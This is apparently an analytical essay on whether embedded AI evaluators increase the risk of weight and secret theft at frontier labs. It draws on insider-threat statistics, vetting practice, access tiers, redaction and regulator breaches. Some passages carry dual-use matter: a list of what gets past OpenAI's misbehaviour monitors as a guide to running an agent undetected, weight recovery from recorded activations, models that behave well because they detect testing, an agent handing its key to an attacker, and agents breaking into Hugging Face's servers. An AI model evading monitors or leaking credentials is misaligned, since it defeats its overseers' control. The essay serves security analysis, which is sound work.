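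**The chance of getting caught** here means the chance of getting caught before the theft. Arresting a long-serving spy after one year instead of ten limits the damage, but somebody who copies a model's weights needs to succeed only once. In the known recent cases, the authorities intercepted 28% of offenders before they had passed anything on. If employees faced those odds and inspectors faced no monitoring at all, an inspector's attempt would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed as an employee's, although the lack of monitoring might also tempt more inspectors to try. Inspectors may also be harder to monitor well, because opening files unrelated to one's own project looks suspicious in an engineer but is part of an inspector's job.

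An evaluator with an engineer's full access has an m of about 3, which is the product of 1.5 for attractiveness, 1.5 for susceptibility and 1.4 for weak monitoring. With a tenth of the access, m falls to 0.3. For m to reach 5 with full access, spy services would have to do about three quarters of the recruiting, instead of the quarter that Herbig found. An m of 5 is therefore pessimistic but possible for an inspector with wide access. For most current evaluators, m is probably below 1.

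### Where the simple sum goes wrong

The formula adds up each insider's small chance of theft as if those chances were independent. Real spies and employees affect one another, so the actual risk can be much larger or much smaller than this sum.

A spy service that wants the weights will look for people who are easy to recruit. Suppose it can identify the easiest recruit and makes one serious attempt. If inspectors resemble employees, adding six inspectors to 500 employees hardly matters, because there is only a 1.2% chance that the easiest recruit is an inspector. With 50 employees, the chance is about 11%. Even if the easiest recruit is an inspector, that inspector is likely to be only slightly easier to recruit than the easiest employee.

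But if inspectors as a group are easier to recruit than employees, for example because nobody monitors their laptops, the service will always choose an inspector, however many employees there are. If its best employee target would give it a 2% chance of success and an inspector would give it 6%, the insider risk triples. If insider risk was half of the total, the total doubles. With an N of 500 and an m of 3, the formula would have given a rise of 1.8%. By the same logic, inspectors who are harder to recruit than the easiest employee add no risk.

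Real intelligence services seem to fall between choosing at random and choosing perfectly. They rarely know who would agree to spy, and they sometimes recruit people who don't yet have access. Cuban intelligence recruited Velazquez while she was a graduate student, and told Kendall Myers to look for a government job with classified access. RAND lists such placement among the known ways to steal weights, along with bribery and extortion. A service could try it at an evaluation organisation as well as at a lab, and a small organisation with few staff inside the labs might be a faster route to access.

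Inspectors add the least to the risk of theft at labs where an intelligence service already has a source who can reach the weights. The full formula captures this, but the shortcut doesn't. If p were as high as 1%, a lab with an N of 500 would have an insider risk of 99.3%. Six more people with the same p would raise that risk by only 0.04%, whereas the shortcut gives an increase of 1.2%.

That argument has a limit, because intelligence services like to have more than one source. Cuba was running Velazquez and both Myerses at the same time as Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba. An extra source can check another's reports and keep working if the other is arrested or changes jobs. A lab also trains new models every few months, so a service that has stolen one will probably want the next.

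Montes's case also contradicts the assumption that insiders turn independently. Velazquez befriended her at graduate school, judged that she would be willing and recruited her. Montes then reported to Cuba for 17 years and did far more damage than Velazquez. A disloyal evaluator could similarly recruit a member of staff without accessing the weights. Evaluators interview staff as part of their work, which is a good way to learn who has access and who is unhappy. This is a reason to set m somewhat higher than access alone would suggest.

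Newcomers can also change how everyone else behaves. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants, but Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the plants less secure. More guards mean a higher chance that one of them is working with terrorists, and each guard may take less care if others seem to be on watch. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless.

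Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the answer depends on how one models the guards' slacking. If each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force becomes much more effective than Sagan's ever does, and its effectiveness never collapses. If the reduction is 5%, the force soon approaches 100% effectiveness. Nobody had public data to show which version was right, and nobody has such data for AI labs. It is quite possible that some engineers would report fewer security problems if they assumed that inspectors were looking for those problems.

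Bunn also mentioned that plants hiring guards in a hurry might check their backgrounds less thoroughly. Sagan later told Stanford News, in *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, that vetting for clearances often becomes less reliable when more people need it. If so, p rises with N, and the risk grows faster than the headcount. Six inspectors won't overload anyone's vetting, but a lab that hires a thousand people in a year might, and so might evaluators if they grow as fast as their funders hope.

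Rules that require two people to act together change the calculation the most. RAND's measures for SL3 include such a rule for sensitive interactions with the weights. A lone traitor then can't take them, and the risk depends on the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2, with each pair having a chance of p × p. For the lab with 500 people and a p of one in 20,000, the insider risk falls from 2.5% a year to about 0.03%. Adding six inspectors who count as authorised people now raises that risk by 2.4%, which is twice the relative increase without the rule but adds less than 0.001 percentage points a year.

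Bunn thought a larger guard force had an advantage here, since a very small one may not have enough people to pair up. An AI lab has plenty of people, so it doesn't need inspectors for that reason. The fall to 0.03% is certainly too optimistic, because members of a pair don't always turn traitor independently. Friends and relatives recruit each other, as Herbig's cases show, and a hacker with one willing insider may only need to steal the second person's credentials. If one traitor in twenty could get a partner or a stolen login, the insider risk would be about 0.13%, still a twentieth of what it was without the rule.

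## What access do inspectors need, and what could be taken through it?

A lab can grant access one piece at a time. An inspector checking the reasoning in a safety report needs little more than the report and its evidence, but one checking whether a model conceals its aims may need to experiment on the model. The table lists five kinds of access, with a rough judgement of what a dishonest inspector, or a thief using an honest inspector's account, could take through each. Knowledge of defences covers where the lab's alarms are, what its monitors miss and which weaknesses it has not fixed.

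| Kind of access | Weights | Algorithmic secrets | Knowledge of defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | Almost none | High | Depends on the questions |
| Internal chat and logs | Low, unless someone has posted a password | High | High |
| Queries to unreleased models | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Model internals, on company machines | Moderate to high | High | Moderate |
| A copy of the weights held elsewhere | Complete | Moderate | Low |

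### Documents and interviews

Outside reviews of AI companies have often relied on documents and interviews. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the company gave it internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An inspector can use such material to check whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey's small sample and wording made it weak evidence either way. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, some of which had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

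An inspector can also compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but judged that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reader of the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

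The weakness of this kind of access is that the company chooses the documents. Inspectors can request a file only if they know or guess that it exists, which is one reason to interview staff as well.

Model weights are too large to steal through conversation. Speaking two terabytes of text at 150 words a minute would take more than 4,000 years. But someone could explain in an hour how a lab filters its training data or keeps a large training run stable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to this kind of knowledge. It points out that the most valuable ideas are often compact and easy to pass on, so they can leak through a chat or a visible screen.

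A lab can restrict who opens a document, log each access and block large uploads, but these controls can't stop an inspector from leaving with an idea that a researcher explained aloud. The researcher may have done nothing wrong, because the inspector needed the explanation to judge whether the model was safe. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered theft through human contacts highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs.

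Between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a rival that obtained eight months' worth of algorithmic ideas could train an equally good model with half the computing power.

Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Inspectors make this harder. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR examined benchmark results, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, which many of Anthropic's own researchers probably never see together. An inspector without access to the weights could therefore still know more of a lab's secrets than most of its engineers.

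### Internal chat and logs

Messages and logs are better evidence of what people did than reports are. With them, an inspector can check who opened the weights, whether they had a good reason to, and what managers did after an engineer raised an alarm. Banks forbid their staff to discuss business on personal messaging apps, partly so that supervisors can read the conversations later. But messages and logs don't capture what traders or AI researchers say to each other in person.

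OpenAI has agreed to give Transluce and METR access to some of its logs. Transluce will have many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR will get monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and samples of what the model did during it. These are mainly records of how models behaved. Messages between staff would expose more of the company's secrets. The hacker who breached OpenAI in 2023 got details of its technology from staff discussions alone.

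An inspector can judge how well a lab protects its weights without seeing them. The most useful evidence is the list of people with access, the record of who used it, and the alarms that sounded or should have. But this evidence also describes the lab's defences, so a thief who had it could skip much of the scouting that might expose an intruder. METR recently stress-tested the monitors that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving models. OpenAI could use a list of whatever got past them to fix the monitors, but an attacker could use the same list to learn how to run an AI agent inside the company unnoticed.

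A lab can reduce the danger by letting inspectors search the logs on the lab's own system and take away only short extracts. This protects most of the records, but not the list of weaknesses, which is short and which a diligent inspector would want to write down.

### Queries to unreleased models

Queries let an inspector test a model by setting it tasks and studying what it does. The inspector can repeat the company's own tests, invent new ones, and look for deception that the company missed. Some evaluators will also get checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Comparing checkpoints can show when a fault first appeared.

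A model's answers don't contain its weights, no matter how many an inspector collects, but a rival could train its own model on them. Raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, would be especially useful for this, and companies often hide it from customers. Transluce's staff will be able to read it. A lab can cap the number of queries and look for unusual patterns, but evaluators send unusual queries on purpose.

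Stealing the evaluator's account may be more tempting than collecting answers through it. A new model may be able to break into computer networks, and evaluators sometimes need a version without the safeguards that would prevent this. A criminal who took over such an account could use the model to attack the lab or other companies until the account was closed. Controls against copying the weights wouldn't prevent these attacks, because the weights would stay at the lab.

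Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement also bars it from publishing results about such models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public report would therefore omit any fault that appeared only in an internal model, which is the kind of fault Apollo wants embedded evaluators to catch.

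### Model internals, on company machines

A model can behave well because it is safe or because it has detected that it is being tested. An inspector may need to look inside the model to tell which. Interpretability researchers record a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and try to infer what they represent. They can also alter the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models in this way.

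An inspector can do much of this without permission to copy the weight files. But withholding the files doesn't protect the weights if the lab gives the inspector unlimited activations. Much of a model consists of steps that multiply a list of numbers, x, by a grid of weights, W. Anyone who records enough independent values of x, and the result Wx for each, can solve for W exactly. If W is a 10,000-by-10,000 grid, 10,000 such recordings are enough to recover all 100 million of its weights.

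Whether the thief takes the recordings or solves for W on the lab's own machine, they must still export roughly as much data as if they had copied the weights, or more. A strict limit on how much data can leave the machine therefore protects against both methods.

The limit does little to protect algorithmic secrets. OpenAI says, in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that assessors may receive source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. Source code can contain all of a lab's training methods, and the important part may be only a few pages long. Most safety inspectors have little reason to study the training algorithm, so a lab could often withhold it without weakening the inspection much. METR's work on the pace of AI research is an exception, because it examines why models improve.

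Evaluators may bring software as well as people. Goodfire will use its own platform at OpenAI, and Transluce can use some of its own tools. An attacker who tampered with one of these programs before it reached the lab could run code near the models without recruiting anyone. A lab can inspect the software first or run it on an isolated machine, as it presumably does with other suppliers' software.

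### A copy of the weights held elsewhere

Evaluators with a copy of the model on their own computers could run any test as often as they liked, and the company could not watch them or interfere with the results. Other researchers could then check their work on the same copy. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said reproducing a test may require a model's weights.

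Giving the evaluator a copy of the weights creates a second place from which to steal them. Suppose that the lab and the evaluator each have a 5% chance of having their copy stolen in a given year, independently of each other. The chance that at least one copy is stolen is then 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost double the lab's risk alone. This is much worse than adding six people to the lab's insiders, because the second site attracts outside hackers too. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff would find it hard to match a frontier lab's security, so its risk would probably be above 5%.

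Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them, so a thief would also gain algorithmic secrets. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked through the researchers who had them after about a week. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that it is giving its embedded evaluators a copy of its weights to take away, and it is hard to think of a routine inspection that would justify one.

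### Does it help to keep the work at the lab?

The worry about second sites applies to governments too. Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become a target for cyberattack, so supervision could give attackers another way in. A supervisor of several labs would be a particularly attractive target, because it would hold secrets that the labs keep from one another. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work and the goal is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials so much discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets both conditions.

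One way to answer most of Wills's objection, as it applies to weights, is to divide the work by how sensitive it is. Supervisors could do most of it from their own offices, as British bank regulators do, and go to the lab for the deepest examinations of a model. The weights would then never leave the lab, and the supervisor's own network would contain nothing that could run a stolen model. The lab could monitor the machines inspectors use and close each inspector's account the day they leave.

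It does much less to protect everything else. Supervisors working from their own offices would accumulate documents there, including some that describe training methods or security weaknesses, and whether agencies can keep those files safe is a separate question. Inspectors who visit the lab also leave with what they learned there. During a visit they are insiders, so giving them access to model internals adds to the insider risk just as giving it to an employee would.

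Working on the lab's premises also has drawbacks for the inspection. If the lab supplies the computers, it can see which files inspectors open and which terms they search for, and so work out what they suspect. A dishonest lab could even show them an altered system. Inspectors might reasonably want to keep their notes on a machine the lab doesn't control, but then the lab's security wouldn't protect those notes.

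### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep evaluators on company equipment. OpenAI supplies Transluce with on-site devices and a temporary workspace, much as Anthropic does for METR. OpenAI also lists a secure on-site environment among its protocols for all four assessors.

The two companies differ more over scope. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, which implies broad access. At OpenAI, each evaluator has a defined task. Transluce can ask for more access as its work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A narrow scope limits what a dishonest or careless evaluator could expose, but it also makes it easier for a company to steer evaluators away from a problem.

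OpenAI approves each Transluce employee before they start and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. This is sensible protection against spies, but it also gives the company a say in who examines it. Nobody has reported that OpenAI has rejected anyone for being too critical.

Neither METR at Anthropic nor Transluce at OpenAI takes payment for the work. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI pays for the computing Transluce needs.

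Anthropic says it cannot veto the publication of METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, but Anthropic decides what falls into them. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. METR, Transluce and Apollo are all allowed to tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions.

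Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule guards against publishing a misunderstanding or an office rumour, but it could also delay an employee's warning about neglected security, since such problems may not be documented anywhere.

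### METR's redacted assessment

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 was the first real test of Anthropic's redaction rights. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration. If this is right, it matters to governments as well as AI companies.

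Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR was able to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outside researchers who would interpret that material differently therefore cannot tell how much the conclusions would change.

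On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report. In reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Anthropic's reason for redacting is serious, because a report explaining why its models were improving so fast could help every competitor, including those in countries whose spies would otherwise have to steal that information. But redaction protects the lab only from the report's readers. The METR staff who saw the evidence still know it, so the insider risk is unchanged.

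Anthropic had more power over the text of earlier reviews but used it less. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. This is probably because they had seen much less sensitive information. If so, deeper access will usually bring heavier redaction, and the public will have to take more of the evaluators' conclusions on trust.

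Redaction would be a bigger problem for an assessment of security. It is hard to check a claim that a lab's weights are well protected without details of the protection, and publishing those details would weaken the protection. A lab could reasonably redact nearly all of them, at least until it had fixed any faults, so the public might learn that an evaluator was satisfied but almost nothing about why.

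### Ways to show less

Courts, AI researchers and arms-control negotiators have each looked for ways to let an outsider check something without handing it all over.

In patent lawsuits, a technology company often has to let a rival's experts examine its source code. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model order for such cases. Under it, the experts read the code on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked room at the office of the owner's lawyers. They can't copy the code to another device, but they may request limited portions on paper. Because they could still use what they remember, the order also bars some of them from drafting related patent applications until two years after the case ends.

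A reading room would suit an AI lab's training code and its most sensitive security documents. It would suit chat logs less well, because an inspector has to search through many of them and often doesn't know in advance what to look for. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already include cooling-off periods, which may serve some of the same purpose as the patent bar but wouldn't stop a spy, who would ignore them.

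In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask how much access an audit needs to justify a given degree of confidence, and they define four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This was the highest level any audit had reached in January 2026. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the organisation. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

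By that standard, METR's work at Anthropic probably goes beyond AAL-1 and has some features of AAL-2. The contributors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, who have an interest in wider access, but it seems right that auditors usually need to see more to be more certain. Each step up the scale therefore tends to increase what an auditor could leak.

Brundage and colleagues suggest some ways to weaken that link, such as showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. At a lab where 50 people can reach the weights and insiders account for half the risk of theft, six inspectors with full access and an m of 3 would raise the total risk by 18%. If only two had that access and the other four saw only documents, with an m of 0.05, the increase would be about 6%.

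Another suggestion is to have an AI model read the material and give auditors a summary or answer a particular question. This could spare people from seeing thousands of confidential messages. But the auditors would have to trust the model, which might well be the lab's own, and sometimes they are there to check that model's reliability.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules. It lets a state demand an inspection if it suspects that a site in another country is hiding chemical weapons. Since the site might be an innocent factory or a secret military base, the treaty provides for "managed access". The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present, so that inspectors don't learn what else the site makes. It can also have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings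 at random instead of entering them all.

Several of these methods would work at a lab. A program could confirm that the model in use is the one that evaluators tested, without revealing anything else about it. Random selection would work well for logs, because the lab can't choose which records the inspector sees but keeps the rest private. If 2% of a lab's daily access records contain a serious breach of the rules, an inspector who reads 100 of them at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one.

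Managed access also obliges a state that refuses full access to make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in some other way. OpenAI's published terms are weaker on this point. OpenAI can refuse Transluce's request, and Transluce can publicly disclose the refusal, but the terms don't require OpenAI to offer other evidence.

No state demanded one of these inspections in the treaty's first 28 years, so the rules for them have been tried only in practice runs. The treaty is also less helpful as a guide to what inspectors should look for. Chemical inspectors have lists of the chemicals that concern them, which is why a yes-or-no answer can be enough. Inspectors at an AI lab can write a similar list for security, such as whether anyone acting alone can copy the weights or whether former employees still have working passwords. They can't yet write one for a model's hidden aims,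 so evaluators who study those aims will keep asking for the kinds of access that put the weights at most risk.

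## Are inspectors and their agencies more likely to leak than lab employees?

Individual inspectors don't seem to leak more often than lab employees, though there is little evidence. Their agencies have a worse record. The largest known data losses at regulators came from hackers who broke into the agencies' computers, which background checks on inspectors would not have prevented.

### What a Top Secret clearance checks

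An applicant for a US Top Secret clearance completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about where they have lived, worked and studied over the past ten years, and about their foreign relatives and contacts, debts, arrests, drug use and some kinds of mental health treatment. Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records, and interview the applicant and people who know them, such as colleagues, neighbours and former spouses. Officials then weigh the results against 13 guidelines on matters like foreign influence, money troubles and past carelessness with protected information. The CIA and the National Security Agency add a lie-detector test, but most clearances don't require one.

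The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years, but continuous vetting has largely replaced those reinvestigations. Computers search criminal, financial and other records for as long as someone holds a clearance, so an agency may learn of an arrest within days. Clearance holders must also report foreign travel and close foreign contacts.

This system would suit a permanent government inspectorate better than it suits today's evaluators. Only US citizens can hold a full clearance, and a government agency has to sponsor them. Apollo began in London, and many of the leading AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. Getting a clearance also took about eight months on average in late 2024, so Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would be over long before its staff were cleared.

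### What a lab may ask of its employees

A private company has far less freedom to investigate people. With an applicant's written permission, it can pay a firm to confirm their identity, degrees and past jobs. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, most employers must make a conditional job offer before they ask about criminal convictions. California also restricts credit checks but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which would probably cover anyone who can access the weights. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff.

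Foreign ties are the hardest risk for a lab to vet. A lab can require staff to disclose second jobs or payments from a foreign government, and forbid them from taking work laptops to certain countries. But federal law prohibits discrimination by national origin, so a lab that denied engineers access to the weights because they were born in China would risk losing in court. A clearance investigator, by contrast, can ask about a cousin in Shanghai and treat the answer as a reason for concern.

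A lab does have one advantage in that it can monitor what people do on its own computers. It can record every file an engineer opens and ask about anything odd the same afternoon. For preventing the theft of model weights, this may be more useful than knowing about the engineer's debts.

### What is known about private evaluators

Evaluators are private employers too, so they face much the same limits as labs. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) says that it checks the background and references of people it hires and uses mock interrogations to train them to handle awkward questions. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), which includes an outside auditor's opinion, lists Checkr, a commercial background-checking company, as one of METR's suppliers. New employees also sign a confidentiality agreement.

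A commercial background check would probably uncover a false degree or an undisclosed conviction, but it is much less likely to find a hidden relationship with a foreign intelligence officer. The auditor concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025, but this type of audit doesn't test whether controls work in practice. One control gives METR three days to close a departing employee's accounts. That is a long time if the employee leaves angry, although Anthropic can presumably close accounts on its own systems sooner.

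METR relies heavily on limiting what each person knows. When a lab shares an unreleased model, only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as the "playful-panda lab". METR says these rules are mainly to prevent accidental leaks, but they would also limit what a dishonest employee could learn about projects other than their own.

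Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. This protects their independence, but it also removes a financial reason that lab staff have to guard the company's secrets. An engineer with several million dollars in Anthropic shares would lose money if a rival obtained its methods, while an evaluator would lose mainly a job and a reputation.

### Does a clearance prevent betrayal?

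Vetting probably prevents some leaks, but nobody has measured how many. People who fail vetting don't get the secrets, so nobody finds out whether they would have leaked them. A fair test would give the same secrets to similar people after vetting only half of them, and no government would run it.

Well-known cases show that vetting can fail. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow from 1985 to 1994. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years, and the bureau never gave him one. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with a Top Secret clearance, posted intelligence documents online and kept his access after superiors caught him taking notes on classified material.

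A simple calculation suggests that vetting people before they start work has a modest effect. Suppose vetting rejects 2% of applicants, who are ten times as likely to turn traitor as everyone else. If everyone else has a risk of 1, the average risk is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.18 before vetting and 1 after, a fall of about 15%. If the rejected applicants were fifty times as likely to turn traitor, the risk would fall by about half. This calculation leaves out people whom the questionnaire deters from applying, who may matter more than those who are rejected.

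Stricter screening soon produces many false alarms. In 2003 the US National Academy of Sciences worked through an example in which an agency gives lie-detector tests to 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The example assumed a more accurate test than the Academy thought likely in practice. If the agency sets the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people also fail. If it makes the test lenient enough that only 39 innocent people fail, eight of the ten spies pass. Any method of looking for one disloyal inspector among hundreds would have the same problem.

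### Officials who betrayed their agencies

Bank supervision has the best-documented cases. Rohit Bansal, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, joined Goldman Sachs in July 2014. Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the New York Fed, sent him confidential documents. Bansal used some of the information while advising a bank he had once supervised, although the New York Fed had temporarily barred him from such work. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. Goldman, which had reported the leak, paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

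Other officials have taken secrets for their own benefit. In 2018 a jury convicted Allison Aytes, a former employee of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks. Shortly before resigning in 2015, while looking for a job in the industry, she had copied several banks' confidential plans for how they would be wound up in a crisis. Robert Brian Thompson, an examiner at the Richmond Fed, pleaded guilty in 2024 to trading shares using what he had learned about supervised banks, which made him about $770,000.

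The case closest to espionage involves John Rogers, a senior adviser at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington who worked on international finance and did not inspect banks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison*, Rogers met a Chinese intelligence operative at a conference in China in 2017. Prosecutors say he then passed on restricted information in hotel rooms, during meetings disguised as academic classes, and received money and university posts in return. They also say he removed classification markings from documents before emailing them to his personal account.

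In February 2026 the jury acquitted Rogers of conspiring to commit economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026). It convicted him of lying to investigators, who had asked in 2020 whether he had ever shared restricted information outside the Board. He had answered "Never." In July a judge sentenced him to 38 months in prison, with credit for the nearly 18 months he had already served, South China Morning Post's *Ex-US Fed adviser gets 3 years in prison in China secrets case* (2026) reports. Rogers had kept his job until 2021, and the authorities did not arrest him until January 2025.

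Gross, Aytes, Thompson and Rogers all worked for a regulator when they broke the law. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) together employ roughly 30,000 people. Four convicted offenders in about twelve years works out to one a year for every 90,000 employees. The rate of accusations at AI companies was one a year for every 33,000 employees.

This comparison can't show that regulators' staff are more trustworthy. The four convictions may not be the only ones, and agencies deal with many leaks quietly. It is also easier to accuse someone than to convict them. Still, if inspectors were far more prone to betrayal than employees, it should have shown up in banking, where thousands of examiners have spent decades reading secrets they could sell or trade on.

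### When hackers break into the agency

Hackers have taken much more from regulators than these four people did. In February 2025 Microsoft warned the OCC of suspicious activity in the agency's email system. Intruders had gained access to an administrator's account that could open other people's mailboxes. Bloomberg reported that they had been reading about 100 officials' email since mid-2023, and that the mailboxes held more than 150,000 messages. The OCC told Congress that some of the messages contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. It did not identify the attackers when it disclosed the breach. JPMorgan Chase and BNY, two of the largest banks the OCC supervises, then sent the agency less information electronically.

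One stolen account gave the attackers roughly as much as recruiting a hundred officials would have. The calculation of each inspector's relative risk, m, omits this kind of breach because it treats inspectors as separate people who each have a small chance of leaking. As inspectors send more information back to headquarters, the safety of the secrets depends less on the inspectors' own loyalty.

Another bank regulator, the FDIC, was hacked before the OCC. A congressional committee concluded in 2016 that hackers, probably working for the Chinese government, had broken into the FDIC several times between 2010 and 2013 and reached the computers of senior officials, including the agency's head.

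Vetting files are themselves a target. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most of the US government's background investigations, announced that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people. Most had applied for a security clearance or a sensitive job, and many of the files listed debts, foreign relatives and past drug use. The hackers had used a login belonging to a contractor that carried out background checks. American officials blamed China. An agency that vets AI inspectors would hold similar files on far fewer people, but those files might be more useful to a spy because they would contain the names and weaknesses of people who can get inside every leading lab.

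Private evaluators are smaller targets with smaller security teams. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) explains two security incidents from that year. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal server. A fault in largely AI-written software left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its key to a developer's public models, and the agent handed it over. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its own experiments use so much computing that a sudden surge looked normal.

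The attackers in May seemed to be after money and possibly access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving away passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a way to query one of its databases over the internet, and that database mistakenly held some output from models that were not public. The attackers tried that entry point but apparently missed the flaw that would have let them in. An outside researcher found the flaw and told METR.

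METR called both incidents near-misses, though neither involved model weights, and it published both voluntarily. OpenAI did not publicly disclose its own 2023 breach, so comparing counts of known incidents would be unfair to METR. METR has since hired a head of security and planned to recruit a full-time security engineer.

Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face, a possible evaluator whose servers OpenAI's agents broke into during the summer.

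### When the inspectors' own government misuses them

A government backing an inspection agency can use inspections to spy even if the inspectors are loyal and the agency's computers are secure. The clearest example is the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998. UNSCOM depended on governments for much of its staff, equipment and intelligence. It also ran its own operation to listen to Iraqi radio traffic, hoping to learn how officials were hiding weapons.

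In early 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera system without its leaders' knowledge. According to the paper, the equipment had intercepted Iraqi military communications for nearly three years, and these had little to do with banned weapons.

Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, and the reports suggested it was partly right. UNSCOM had left the country in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. Its replacement hired inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments. Iraq did not admit them until November 2002. The spying gave Iraq a good excuse for the long gap, but it was only one of the reasons, since Iraq had obstructed inspections well before the story broke.

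A government could misuse AI inspectors in similar ways. Its intelligence agencies might ask them what an unreleased model can do, or which foreign organisations are using it. Officials could also pass one lab's methods to a company they favour. Vetting would not prevent this and might make it easier, because a cleared inspector may feel obliged to help an intelligence agency.

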